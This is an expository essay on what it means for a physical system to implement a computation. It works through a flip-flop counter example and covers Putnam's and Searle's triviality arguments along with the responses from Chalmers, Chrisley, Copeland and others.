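# Verifying that a high-level description of a computation matches its physical implementation

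## What it means for a physical system to run a computation

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it actually carries out. A pocket calculator implements addition, and a phone implements the program that sorts its owner's contacts. Many cognitive scientists think that brains implement computations too, and researchers who study the internals of trained neural networks try to find out which computations those networks implement. Each of these claims relates a mathematical object, which has no location or temperature, to a physical system whose state is always changing. Philosophers, computer scientists and physicists have all studied what must hold between the two for such a claim to be true, and how anyone could check it.

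In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined precisely which functions an algorithm can compute, and their definitions turned out to agree. This mathematical theory is settled, but it concerns computation in the abstract and does not determine whether a particular electronic device or brain is running a particular algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation. The problem arises whether one takes algorithms to be abstract objects that a machine must somehow embody or descriptions that a machine must somehow satisfy.

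### Automata, programs and specifications

A finite-state automaton is one of the simplest abstract machines. It has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state. For example, a counter that cycles through four numbers has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its rule, G, adds one, except that 3 goes back to 0. This automaton has no inputs. When an automaton has inputs, its rule uses both the current state and the current input, and it may also produce an output. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes each line of such a rule as (S, I) → (S′, O′), with the old state and input on the left and the new state and output on the right. If the counter had an input that could be either "count" or "hold", its rule would have eight lines instead of four.

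Nobody writes out the automaton's full table for even a small computer, because one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. People instead write a program, a finite text of instructions that determines the whole rule once the effect of each instruction is fixed. A specification states precisely what the program or device should do, and usually leaves open how. For example, "After every tick, show the remainder when the number of ticks so far is divided by four" is a specification that many different programs meet. A program with a mistake in it fails to meet its specification, even on a machine that executes every instruction perfectly.

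### The matching condition

The physical state of a system is its complete condition at a moment, including every voltage, temperature and stray charge. The system changes from one state to a later one according to the laws of physics. We write F for this step, so a system in state p ends up in state F(p).

Physical states form a continuum, while the automaton has only four states, so the two cannot pair off one to one. The common remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to sort the physical states into groups and let each group stand for one computational state. This is coarse-graining: treating many different physical states as one state of the description. The rule that does the sorting is a mapping, f, which assigns each relevant physical state to a state of the abstract computation. On the simplest account, the system implements the automaton when

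f(F(p)) = G(f(p)) for every relevant physical state p.

The left-hand side of the equation gives the abstract state reached by running the physics and then translating the result, and the right-hand side gives the one reached by translating first and then applying the abstract rule. The two states must be the same. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) draws the two routes as the sides of a square, and the diagram "commutes" when both lead to the same state. If the automaton has inputs, f has to translate those too, and the equation becomes f(F(p, i)) = G(f(p), f(i)).

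The equation already rules out some systems. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) applies it to a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid and is steered by the waves its earlier bounces left behind. The waves store a record of the droplet's path, and a well-timed shift in the bouncing makes the droplet retrace that path and erase the record. Dehghani does not call the system a computer despite this memory, partly because the experiment provides no set of abstract states and no rule that the droplet's motion follows.

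The word "relevant" excludes cases such as a counter that someone has unplugged or dropped in the sea, but states that the system could enter and never does still count. Chalmers (1996) insists on this in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, because a system that once passed through the right sequence of states has matched only one of the automaton's possible runs.

### A counter made of two flip-flops

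A flip-flop is a small circuit with two stable conditions. Its output wire sits either near zero volts or near the supply voltage, say 3.3 volts, and can change only when a tick arrives from the clock, a regular electrical pulse. The kind needed here also has a control wire. When the tick comes, the flip-flop switches to its other condition if the control wire is at a high voltage and stays as it was if the voltage is low.

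The counter consists of two of these flip-flops, one for the ones digit and one for the twos digit. The control wire of the ones flip-flop connects to the supply, so the ones flip-flop switches on every tick. The output of the ones flip-flop connects to the control wire of the twos flip-flop, so the twos flip-flop switches only if the ones output was high just before the tick.

The mapping f works in two stages. Voltages become bits: an output below 0.8 volts counts as 0, and an output above 2.0 volts counts as 1. Then the bits become a number, twice the twos bit plus the ones bit. The first stage rests on a convention. Designers of ordinary computers chose high for 1 and low for 0, but Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, point out for a simple two-way switch that the opposite labelling is just as valid. (Swap the labels here and the same circuit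 counts down.)

Between 0.8 and 2.0 volts f assigns nothing at all. The gap leaves some room for noise, though the outputs do pass through it while they switch. So let F run from the moment just before one tick to the moment just before the next, when the voltages have settled. Typical values look like this, with the twos output written first:

| Volts before tick | f(p) | Volts after tick | f(F(p)) | G(f(p)) | f(F(p)) with the connecting wire broken |
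|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0.1, 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1, 3.2 | 1 | 3.1, 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3.1, 0.2 | 2 | 3.1, 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.1, 3.2 | 3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the row that starts from 1, the ones output is at 3.2 volts, so the twos flip-flop's control wire is high. When the tick comes, both flip-flops switch. The voltages are now 3.1 and 0.2, so the bits are 1 and 0, and the number is 2. The abstract rule also gives G(1) = 2, without using the voltages. The two routes agree in this row and in the other three.

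Each row stands for a vast number of physical states. The ones output might be 3.2 volts on one run and 2.9 volts on another, when the chip is warmer, and f gives the same result for both. The equation has to hold for all of those states.

If the wire between the flip-flops breaks and the loose control wire settles at a low voltage, the ones flip-flop still switches on every tick, but the twos flip-flop never does. The last column of the table shows the result. The circuit still does what G requires from 0 and from 2, so someone who starts it at 0 and watches a single tick won't notice the fault. But it goes from 1 to 0, where G gives 2, so the equation fails.

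The broken circuit still implements an automaton without error, but a different one, in which 0 and 1 alternate and 2 and 3 alternate. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the device was for. According to Horsman and colleagues, when the description and the system disagree, a scientist corrects the description, whereas an engineer corrects the system.

Some faults are worse because no rule on the numbers 0 to 3 can describe the resulting behavior. Suppose the wire is whole but has a bad joint. It passes a 3.2-volt signal well enough, but weakens a 2.1-volt signal so much that the twos flip-flop registers it as low. Both voltages count as 1 under f, so the circuit goes to 2 from some physical states that f maps to the number 1, and to 0 from others. The current number no longer determines the next one. Dehghani calls this failure representative dependence. He also states that if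 physical states in the same group always lead to states in the same group, exactly one abstract rule fits them.

The match does not always have to be exact. Horsman and colleagues require only that the translated physical outcome lie within some tolerance ε of the abstract prediction, and the right ε depends on the purpose; a student exercise can allow more than a search for the Higgs boson. A machine that computes with continuous quantities needs this tolerance. The counter can be checked for exact equality because its coarse-graining already maps slightly different physical states to the same number.

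### Levels of description, and intervention

Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) phrases them as questions: what problem does the system solve, what representations and processes does it use, and how are those physically realised? The counter's task is to keep track of ticks in cycles of four. Its algorithm is to hold the count in binary and carry. Its physical realisation is a pair of transistor circuits, though relays or gears would also work.

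Different algorithms can perform the same task. A designer could build the counter from four flip-flops, with exactly one high at any time, and pass the high voltage to the next flip-flop at each tick. With a suitable f, that circuit also satisfies the matching condition for G, so a match at the level of the four numbers is not enough to distinguish the two designs. Anyone who claims that a device counts in binary has to describe it in more detail, giving a rule for each bit (the ones bit always changes, and the twos bit changes exactly when the old ones bit was 1) and matching each bit to its own piece of hardware.

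Marr's name for the task level, "computational", can mislead, because philosophers who ask which computation a system implements usually have his algorithmic level in mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, warns of the same clash in terminology. The labels "task", "algorithm" and "physical realisation" are less likely to mislead.

Watching a system run reveals only the transitions it happens to make. We can test others by intervening, which means setting part of the system to a chosen value and observing what follows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a circuit of three logic gates. It describes holding the output of one inner gate at 1, which cuts that output off from the gate's inputs, and letting the rest of the circuit run. We can do the same with the counter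 by stopping it at 2, forcing its ones output high, and letting one tick pass. A working counter then goes to 0, while the one with the broken wire goes to 2. The paper builds a general account of implementation, called causal abstraction, on the requirement that interventions on the detailed system and on the simple description have matching effects.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about implementation often run together questions that have different answers.

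Explanations of what makes it true that a physical system runs a computation usually start by requiring the system's behavior to match the computation, but this condition alone is too permissive. Horsman and colleagues represent the match with a square diagram, and they draw the same square for a successful physics experiment, in which the outcome agrees with a theory's prediction. If a match were enough, a planet would be running the program an astronomer uses to predict its motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that being able to model rivers and ecosystems on computers does not mean that rivers compute.

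The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary objects, including rocks, implement every finite-state automaton. Two responses to this problem differ on whether computation requires a user. Horsman and her coauthors define a computer as a physical system that something uses to predict the outcome of an abstract process, so they require a user, though it need not be human or conscious. Chalmers requires no user. He accepts that every system implements some trivial computation but sees no harm in this, because a complex computation constrains a system's causal structure so much that very few systems implement it. Whether so few do depends largely on which mappings between physical and computational states are allowed.

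Checking whether a system runs a computation is a separate problem from defining what that means. The counter is easy to check if f is known and the details it ignores are harmless, because a tester can set each of the four states, let one tick pass, and observe the result. An adder for 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 10^22 years. The adder may still be correct, since its correctness depends on the circuit and not on whether anyone can check it. Engineers begin with a design and a specification, but someone who studies a brain or a trained network usually has neither, and has to propose both the rule and the mapping before there is anything to test.

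Computational functionalism is the view that having a mind, or being conscious, consists in implementing the right computation. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, describes the closely related computational theory of mind in a similar way, as the view that a system has mental states if and only if it implements a particular computation. Chalmers argues that the right computational structure is sufficient for a mind, contrasting thinking with digestion. A stomach implements some computation, as everything does, but another system could implement the same computation without digesting anything. On his view, thinking is different because any system that implements certain computations thinks.

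This is why the criterion for implementation has drawn far more debate than examples like counters and adders would justify. A criterion loose enough to imply that a rock counts to four doesn't matter to engineers, but for a computational functionalist it would also imply that the rock has a mind, as Chalmers observes of Putnam's argument. On this view, if what a system computes depended on which mapping an observer preferred, then whether anyone is conscious would depend on that preference too.

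## The argument that any object runs any program

A triviality argument concludes that, on some criterion for implementation, almost every physical system implements almost every computation. The earliest one seems to come from the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, dates it to the 1970s and describes its example of a bucket of water in the sun. The water's molecules are always moving, and the bucket has the functional organization of a human being if its states are grouped in a suitable way.

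Searle (1990) made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Sprevak (2012), in *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation*, calls this an informal argument. Searle does not show that the wall contains the right pattern, although this is plausible because a typical wall contains more than 10^25 atoms. Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument includes a procedure for finding the pattern.

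### Putnam's theorem

Putnam's argument attacked computational functionalism, which, according to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), he had done more than any other philosopher to make the dominant theory of mind in the 1960s and 1970s. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he set out to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, *What is a physical realization*, 2017). "Realization" here means implementation, and an open system is one that nothing shields from its surroundings, such as a rock. The automata have no inputs or outputs. According to *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), by the theorem any such object will go through any chosen number of steps of any such automaton in any chosen stretch of time.

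The proof starts from a physical principle that Putnam calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which states that an ordinary open system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argues that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock reaches every such system, so its state always differs slightly from any earlier one. Chalmers doubts that this holds everywhere, since signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state. He accepts the principle anyway, because a theorem about every system that never repeats a state would still be strong.

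Suppose we follow a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, in seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to 12:01, let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no state belongs to two of these sets.

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, going through the sequence ABABABA in seven steps. He maps s1, s3, s5 and s7 to A, and s2, s4 and s6 to B. The rock then counts as being in A for the first minute and in B for the second, and by 12:07 it has gone through the whole sequence. The proof needs the principle about repetition because if the rock had been in the same total state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would have had to count as both A and B, and the mapping would fail.

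The recipe works for other automata too. The four-state counter goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 in seven steps. If we map s1 and s5 to 0, s2 and s6 to 1, s3 and s7 to 2, and s4 to 3, the same rock implements the counter over the same seven minutes. We work out the automaton's run on paper first and then label the rock's states to fit. If F is one minute of physics, the matching condition f(F(p)) = G(f(p)) holds for every total state p that the rock passes through before 12:06.

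Many readers feel that Putnam's grouping is illegitimate, since s1, s3, s5 and s7 have nothing in common except that he calls them A. But Sprevak points out that scientists often group unconnected regions of a system's possible states. Very different arrangements of a rock's particles can have the same net electric charge, and a desktop computer may be in the same computational state when the signals are in quite different components. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection either. He sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time, because the clock times only determine which total states belong to s1, and s1 is then a fixed set.

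If the theorem is true, it raises a problem for functionalists about people as well as rocks. Shagrir notes that a brain is also an ordinary open system, so his own brain would implement every automaton that suffices for a mind and, according to functionalism, he would have all possible minds at once.

### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers accepts Putnam's physics and his grouping of physical states, but objects to how Putnam reads the word "if". The automaton's rule is that if it is in state A, it goes to state B. For Chalmers, a system implements this rule only if it would go from A to B whenever it was in A, however it got there (perhaps leaving aside extraordinary surroundings). This counterfactual condition also requires that the system would have made the right transitions from states and inputs that did not occur. Putnam's rock satisfies the rule only in the sense that it made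 the right transitions during seven particular minutes.

The transitions that the rock did make depended on its surroundings, since the proof requires the rock to be open to them. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly, and its total state a moment later would almost certainly have been outside all seven sets, which contain only states from the sunny run. The mapping gives such a state no label. So s3 does not reliably lead to s4, nor A to B.

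Putnam tried to show that the transitions were causal. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state at one moment, and the physical conditions at its boundary from then on, could work out everything the rock would do next. Chalmers replies that this being has too much information. The boundary conditions during the next minute include whether the cloud is there, and given those conditions, the rock's next state obviously follows. For the rock to count as implementing the automaton, its present state must determine its next state, given the laws of nature and perhaps the present conditions around it.

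Chalmers also objects that the rock has nothing corresponding to states that never came up. In the counter with the broken wire, for example, a run that starts from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 and never reaches 2 or 3. Putnam's recipe finds physical states to call 0 and 1 and leaves the others without any. One could pick some states that the rock was never in and call them 2 and 3, but there is no reason to think that the first would lead to the second. (Read as a mere record, "whenever the rock is in 2, it goes to 3" comes out true, because the rock is never in 2.)

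The rock therefore reproduces only a trace, the list of states from a single run. Putnam's two-state automaton and the broken counter can produce the same trace, even though one has states and transitions that the other lacks. Bishop claims only the weaker result that any open system implements the trace of one run on a known input, and bases an argument about consciousness on it.

Earlier in the book, Putnam answered a related objection, that the rock might have gone into B even if it had not been in A. He replied that such claims depend on how similar one possible world is to another, a notion vaguer than the one they are supposed to explain. Chalmers's condition covers all situations in which the system is in A, or perhaps most of them, whether or not they resemble the actual one. He compares it with the law of gravity, which would not count as a law if it held only from 12:00 to 12:07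 today because of unusual surroundings.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to get around these objections. He supposes that the system contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably passes through a long series of different states whatever happens around it. He also supposes that it contains a dial, a part with many possible positions that stays in whichever one it is put. Neither is rare. Chalmers suggests that most physical systems probably have some part that works as a clock, and that marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

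Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. After one tick the system is in [i + 1, j]. For the automaton of the broken counter, the mapping assigns these numbers:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dial at 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The dial is at 1, so the system goes 0, 1, 0, 1. But if someone had turned it to 2, the system would have gone 2, 3, 2, 3, as the automaton requires. A cloud doesn't change the labels, because they depend only on the clock and the dial.

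The same method works for every automaton without input. For each dial position j, choose a starting state P_j, and keep adding dial positions until every state of the automaton turns up somewhere. Then let

f([i, j]) = G^(i−1)(P_j),

which means that one applies the rule G to the starting state i − 1 times. One tick of the clock takes [i, j] to [i + 1, j], whose label is G^i(P_j), and that is just G applied to the old label. So the matching condition is true of every clock state and dial position, including those that never occur. Only the last state of the clock causes trouble, because nothing follows it. Chalmers deals with this by assuming a clock with an endless series of states, and he thinks that most continuous systems probably contain one.

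The counterfactual condition alone therefore does not block the triviality argument for automata without input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says the argument works because one can define physical states however one likes, including by joining them with "or". It credits Putnam with extending the argument to the full counterfactual structure, but the proof with the clock and the dial is Chalmers's. Chalmers's result is slightly weaker than Putnam's because it does not apply to systems without a reliable clock.

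This does not trouble Chalmers much, because he thinks automata without input were never a plausible description of a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, so the states form chains that end in loops, and some chains may merge. A wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of a person's life, could go through the same sequence of states as that life, but neither could have gone through a different sequence. Chalmers argues that even someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed has possible inputs, though none arrive, because stimulating their optic nerve or visual cortex would change their internal state in interesting ways.

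### Adding inputs and outputs

For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside. He did not claim that a rock implements such automata, because inputs and outputs, unlike internal states, cannot be matched to just anything. If an automaton's inputs have to come through sense organs and its outputs have to be movements, then a rock lacks the necessary organs, as Shagrir says.

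*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (Bishop, 2020) illustrates the argument with a machine that cycles through three states, Q1, Q2 and Q3, and takes a brake as its input. The machine moves to the next state when the brake is off and stays put when it is on. Suppose we know in advance that the brake will be off, then on, then off. Starting from Q1, the machine goes to Q2, stays there, and then goes to Q3. A digital counter that goes 1, 2, 3, 4 can produce the same trace if we label 1 as Q1, both 2 and 3 as Q2, and 4 as Q3.

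But if the brake had been off at the second step, the machine would have gone from Q2 to Q3. The counter would still have gone from 2 to 3, and 3 is labeled Q2. Changing that label to Q3 would make it wrong for the run that actually took place. Chalmers objects to Putnam's limited claim on these grounds. The internal states follow one another in the same order whatever the input is, so they cannot follow a rule that depends on the input. A dial doesn't help, because the two runs begin in the same state and separate later.

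Chalmers again adds the missing part, this time an input memory, which is a subsystem that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a written list would. The list after "off, on" differs from the list after "off, off", so we can label the first Q2 and the second Q3 without conflict. In general, the mapping labels each list with the state that the automaton would reach from its initial state after those inputs. Each further input adds one item to the list and moves the automaton one step, and the new list's label always matches the automaton's new state. After n steps of the brake there are 2^n possible lists, each with a label. Other dial positions supply any states that the automaton cannot reach from its initial state.

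Any system with a dial and an input memory implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output behavior as the system. Chalmers illustrates this with two devices that nobody could tell apart from outside. The first outputs zero whatever it receives. The second receives a number and tests exhaustively whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whether or not the number is prime.

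Suppose the first device has a dial and an input memory, and someone enters the number 91. The memory now contains "91", and it gains one blank after each further step with no new number. Suppose also that the prime tester, given 91, would divide it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and after six steps would find that 7 is a factor. The mapping therefore labels "91 and six blanks" as the state in which the tester has found the factor 7. If someone had entered 97 instead, the memory would have held a different list, and its labels would have matched the tester's work on 97. Every transition is correct, including those that did not happen. By the definition, the device is testing numbers for primality, although it only prints zeros and keeps a list, and whoever drew up the mapping did all the dividing. Chalmers finds this very counterintuitive but thinks that, for automata of this kind, "we are stuck with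 it".

### Why Putnam thought functionalism collapses into behaviorism

A behaviorist holds that to be in pain, or to believe something, is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalism was supposed to improve on this by treating mental states as functional states. Block uses pain as an example in *Troubles with Functionalism*, and in *What is functionalism* he explains functional states with a two-state automaton that announces whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. Something counts as a state of this automaton because of its place in the automaton's rule, which includes its relations to the other state as well as to the outputs. Two creatures could therefore behave alike and still have different minds if different processes connect their inputs to their outputs.

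Under Putnam's limited claim, every system with the right outputs implements the automaton, so having a certain functional organization would be the same as behaving as if one had it. He concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

Putnam's version of the argument fails because a system that behaves correctly may still lack the right internal transitions for inputs it never received. The argument nearly succeeds if the system also has a memory of its inputs. Two people who would behave the same way in every situation implement the same automata if each carries a dial in a pocket and a video camera that records the inputs. If minds depend only on which finite-state automata a system implements, these two people are mentally the same. Chalmers remarks that the need for a camera and a dial is little comfort to a functionalist who wants to avoid behaviorism.

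A more familiar case is a giant lookup table, an example Chalmers takes from Ned Block. The table is a tree in which each branch stands for a possible input and each node holds a ready-made output. The device starts at the root, follows the branch for each input, and prints the output stored at the node it reaches. It never calculates anything, but its position in the tree records all the inputs so far, which gives it a built-in input memory. If its answers matched a person's, it might well count as implementing every finite-state automaton that described the person.

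Chalmers says "may" because any real tree is finite. With ten possible inputs at each step, a tree covering twenty steps needs 10^20 nodes at its outer edge, and no transition is possible from those nodes. Whether the tree implements the automaton depends on whether we disregard the missing transitions. Chalmers asks whether a human being, whose life is also finite, differs in this respect. Even if only an infinite table qualified, he would find it troubling to have to call it as conscious as we are.

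Chalmers gives another argument that leads to behaviorism, which he says Putnam does not mention and which needs neither a camera nor a strange grouping of states. It relies on a theorem in automata theory about reducing an automaton to the fewest states that give the same behavior. The prime tester that always outputs zero, for instance, reduces to a single state with the output zero. Any two automata with the same relation between inputs and outputs reduce to the same simpler one, and a system that implements either of them also implements the simpler one. The argument then adds the principle that if the simpler automaton is enough to produce a creature's behavior, any further structure is irrelevant. Together, these premises imply that creatures that behave alike have the same mental properties. To resist this conclusion, a functionalist must reject the principle or deny that finite-state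 automata are the right description of a mind. Rejecting the principle seems reasonable to anyone who thinks it matters how a creature arrives at its answers.

### What each version proves

| Version | Systems it covers | What they implement | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's wall | Any big enough object | Any program | A matching pattern among the molecules, which he asserts without constructing it |
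| Putnam, without inputs | Open systems that never repeat a total state | One run of any automaton without input | No requirement about transitions that did not happen |
| Clock and dial | Systems that contain both | Every automaton without input, in full | A clock that never runs out of states |
| Putnam, with inputs and outputs | Systems with the right outputs for every input | One run, on the inputs actually received | No requirement about other inputs |
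| Input memory and dial | Systems that contain both and have the right outputs for every input | Every finite-state automaton with those outputs | A memory with a different state for every sequence of inputs |

Only the constructions that Chalmers added satisfy the counterfactual condition. The one that allows inputs does not apply to rocks, because they don't behave in the required way. The conclusion that everything has a mind therefore follows only if minds are described as automata without input. The conclusion that only behavior matters is harder to avoid.

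Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations among program states, would probably exclude the wall. But he thought this would not help anyone who wanted to discover that the brain is a computer, because a physical state is a computational state only if someone assigns it that role. Chalmers answers that the wall almost certainly fails the counterfactual condition, and that whether a system meets this condition is objective. This is a good answer to the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but it is less decisive against Searle's claim about roles, which he did not base on the wall example.

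All these arguments allow any grouping of physical states. Geiger and colleagues point out that both Putnam's and Searle's versions also treat each state of the automaton as having no parts. They add that a similar result holds for neural networks, even under causal requirements, if the mapping is completely unrestricted. As a remedy, Chalmers replaces these automata with combinatorial state automata, whose states have several components, and requires a separate part of the physical system for each component. For example, a list of past inputs can stand for the whole state of a prime tester, but it has no separate parts for the number under test and the current divisor.

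## Requirements meant to rule out arbitrary mappings

Suppose someone scratches 47 and 38 into a rock, then types 47 + 38 into a pocket calculator. The calculator shows 85. The rock shows only the scratches, but they record its inputs, so a mapping can label a rock with these scratches 85, a rock with 12 and 30 scratched into it 42, and so on for every pair of numbers. Because the labels would also have been right for other scratches, the rock meets the counterfactual condition and implements an adder, even though it never displays the sum.

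Philosophers have proposed several further requirements to exclude mappings like this one. Schweizer would add none of them. He defends the simple mapping account, which requires only the matching condition, because it takes the mathematical theory of computation as it is and "adds no substantive assumptions". But the account also implies that the rock performs addition.

### Separate parts

Chalmers replaces the finite-state automaton with a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each component can take a finite number of values. The rule gives each component's next value as a function of the old list and the input, though often that value depends on only a few neighboring components.

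A physical system implements such an automaton if it meets two conditions. First, its state divides into one part for each component of the automaton's state, each part occupies its own region of space, and a mapping takes the states of each part to the values of its component. Second, every combination of part states and inputs causes the next combination that the rule specifies. The scratched rock fails because it has a region for each of the two numbers but none for the digits of the sum.

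The counter made of two flip-flops passes. Its list is [twos bit, ones bit], and each bit has its own circuit. Now compare a rock that contains a reliable clock in each half, with these labels:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half (twos bit) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right half (ones bit) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both clocks start at 1, the rock counts 0, 1, 2, 3. But if the left clock starts at 1 and the right clock at 2, the bits are 0 and 1, so the count is 1 and the next count should be 2. The clocks move to 2 and 3, where both labels are 0, so the count becomes 0 instead. The left half changes independently of the right half, whereas in the real counter a wire lets the ones bit control the twos bit.

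To rule out arbitrary mappings, Chalmers requires a system to have parts that can vary independently. For every finite combinatorial-state automaton, there is a finite-state automaton that can do the same things, but the combinatorial one is much harder to implement. With n parts that have k states each, there are k^n combinations, and each must lead to the right next state in every part. Because this requirement is demanding even without inputs, Chalmers can also apply it to a blind, deaf and paralysed person without looking for inputs at the optic nerve.

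Writing the state as a list does not by itself restrict the mapping. Sprevak notes that one can turn any list into a single number, 2^S1 × 3^S2 × 5^S3 and so on, without losing information. The counter's four lists become 1, 2, 3 and 6, which makes it an ordinary finite-state automaton again. The restriction comes entirely from requiring a separate physical part for each item in the list. Without that requirement, one clock could supply both of the rock's bits. "The ones bit is 1" could mean that the clock is at 2 or 4, and "the twos bit is 1" that it is at 3 or 4. Every transition would be right, and the rock would count in binary even though no part of it corresponded to either bit.

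Requiring each component to occupy its own region of space is too strict, however. Sprevak cites the mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory in which pulses travel through the same space and only their timing distinguishes them. Signals at different radio frequencies can also share a region. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, which lets a computer move data while a program runs and keep track of it with pointers. He suggests that such a computer implements a larger automaton that includes the pointers, and that a purely mathematical relation links this automaton to the original one. Sprevak thinks that the idea of independent components is right but that nobody has yet explained it adequately. If what a system computes is to be objective, independence cannot just mean that we treat the components as independent.

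He also argues that requiring separate regions is not enough. If an object has n regions that touch one another, each region is itself an open system, so by Putnam's theorem each goes through any sequence of states we like. If we count whatever happens at the shared borders as signals between the regions, the whole object goes through any sequence of lists. Sprevak says that extending this from a single run to the counterfactual condition "is not hard", but he does not do it, and Chalmers gives a reason to think that this is the difficult step.

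The labels still hold after someone recombines the parts only if each part contains a record of what every part was doing a moment before. In an automaton with three components, each record then becomes about three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. If a longer record needs more space, the system soon outgrows the known universe, though a quantity that could store unlimited detail would avoid this. Chalmers would still like to exclude these systems, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

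Chalmers hopes to derive conditions for implementing every other kind of machine by translating it into a combinatorial automaton. Sprevak objects that the translation loses distinctions that matter to computer scientists. A Turing machine, for example, keeps its data on a tape and its control states in a head that reads and writes symbols on the tape. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over every square in between. In the translation, head and tape become components of one list, and any component may depend directly on any other. One could add the lost distinctions back, but other architectures need different and often incompatible additions. So a calculator can genuinely match a combinatorial automaton that leaves out part of how the calculator works.

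### Causes, inputs and outputs

An animated Turing machine on a computer screen goes through exactly the same states as a real one. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, says that the screen only depicts a Turing machine, because no picture on it causes the next. He insists on causes not only to exclude rocks but also because we use computational descriptions to predict and explain. Someone who knows that a calculator adds can predict its answer to a sum nobody has typed before. Putnam's labels let us predict that the rock will be in state A at a certain time, but only because we will apply the label A to whatever state it is in then.

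Putnam called his transitions causal in a sense taken from mathematical physics, and his own example shows how weak that sense is. If Smith's face twitches exactly when he drops a stone on a glass, we could predict the broken glass from the twitch as well as from the dropped stone, and the physics does not distinguish the two relations. Chrisley replies that a notion that cannot separate causes from coincidences is not a notion of causation. He admits that a full account of ordinary causation may take a long time to develop, so his requirement is only as clear as our everyday judgments about causes.

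Requiring real causal links between states does not rule out every arbitrary mapping, since each state of a reliable clock really does cause the next. Chrisley also requires inputs and outputs whose physical form we specify in advance. If the output must be a character on a video display, his office wall fails because changes in the wall do not affect the display. Sprevak explains that without a specified physical form, one could treat a thin layer at an object's surface as its inputs and outputs, and label the states of this layer as freely as those inside. Requiring a calculator to have buttons and visible numerals rules out the rock.

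This leaves the inside of the device unconstrained, so the zero-printing device that keeps a list of its inputs still counts as testing numbers for primality. Requiring every internal state to affect the output would exclude this device, because its list has no effect on what it prints. But Chalmers points out that this requirement might exclude too much, because a genuine prime tester that prints zero whatever it finds also has internal states that don't affect its output.

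In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) holds that to compute is to execute an algorithm, which requires an architecture that supports the algorithm's operations. He describes both in a formal specification and uses a labelling scheme to match parts of a physical object to parts of the architecture. The object computes a function if the specification is true of it under the labels and the match is what he calls an honest model. A model is honest if nobody devised the labels after the event to give the right results, and if the labels remain right for inputs that the object did not receive.

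Scheutz explains in *Do Walls Compute After All?* how the honesty conditions address Searle's wall. To make the wall run WordStar, one would record the contents of every register in a real computer while it ran the program, then label patches of the wall to match. The real computer does all the computing, and the labels are useless once the record ends.

The demand for an architecture also matters in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, where Campbell and Yang consider the mapping from the planets' positions, velocities and masses at one time to those at a later time. This mapping is natural and would also have been right for other starting positions. Copeland answers that one algorithm for the laws of motion needs registers whose bits shift one place to the right, and that the solar system has no such registers. Campbell and Yang argue that his account still implies that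 every deterministic system computes some function, and they recommend accepting this. The ordinary word "compute" may not apply to rocks, but they think a theory of mind needs a technical notion of computation, which can apply to rocks as long as rocks do not perform the computations that produce minds.

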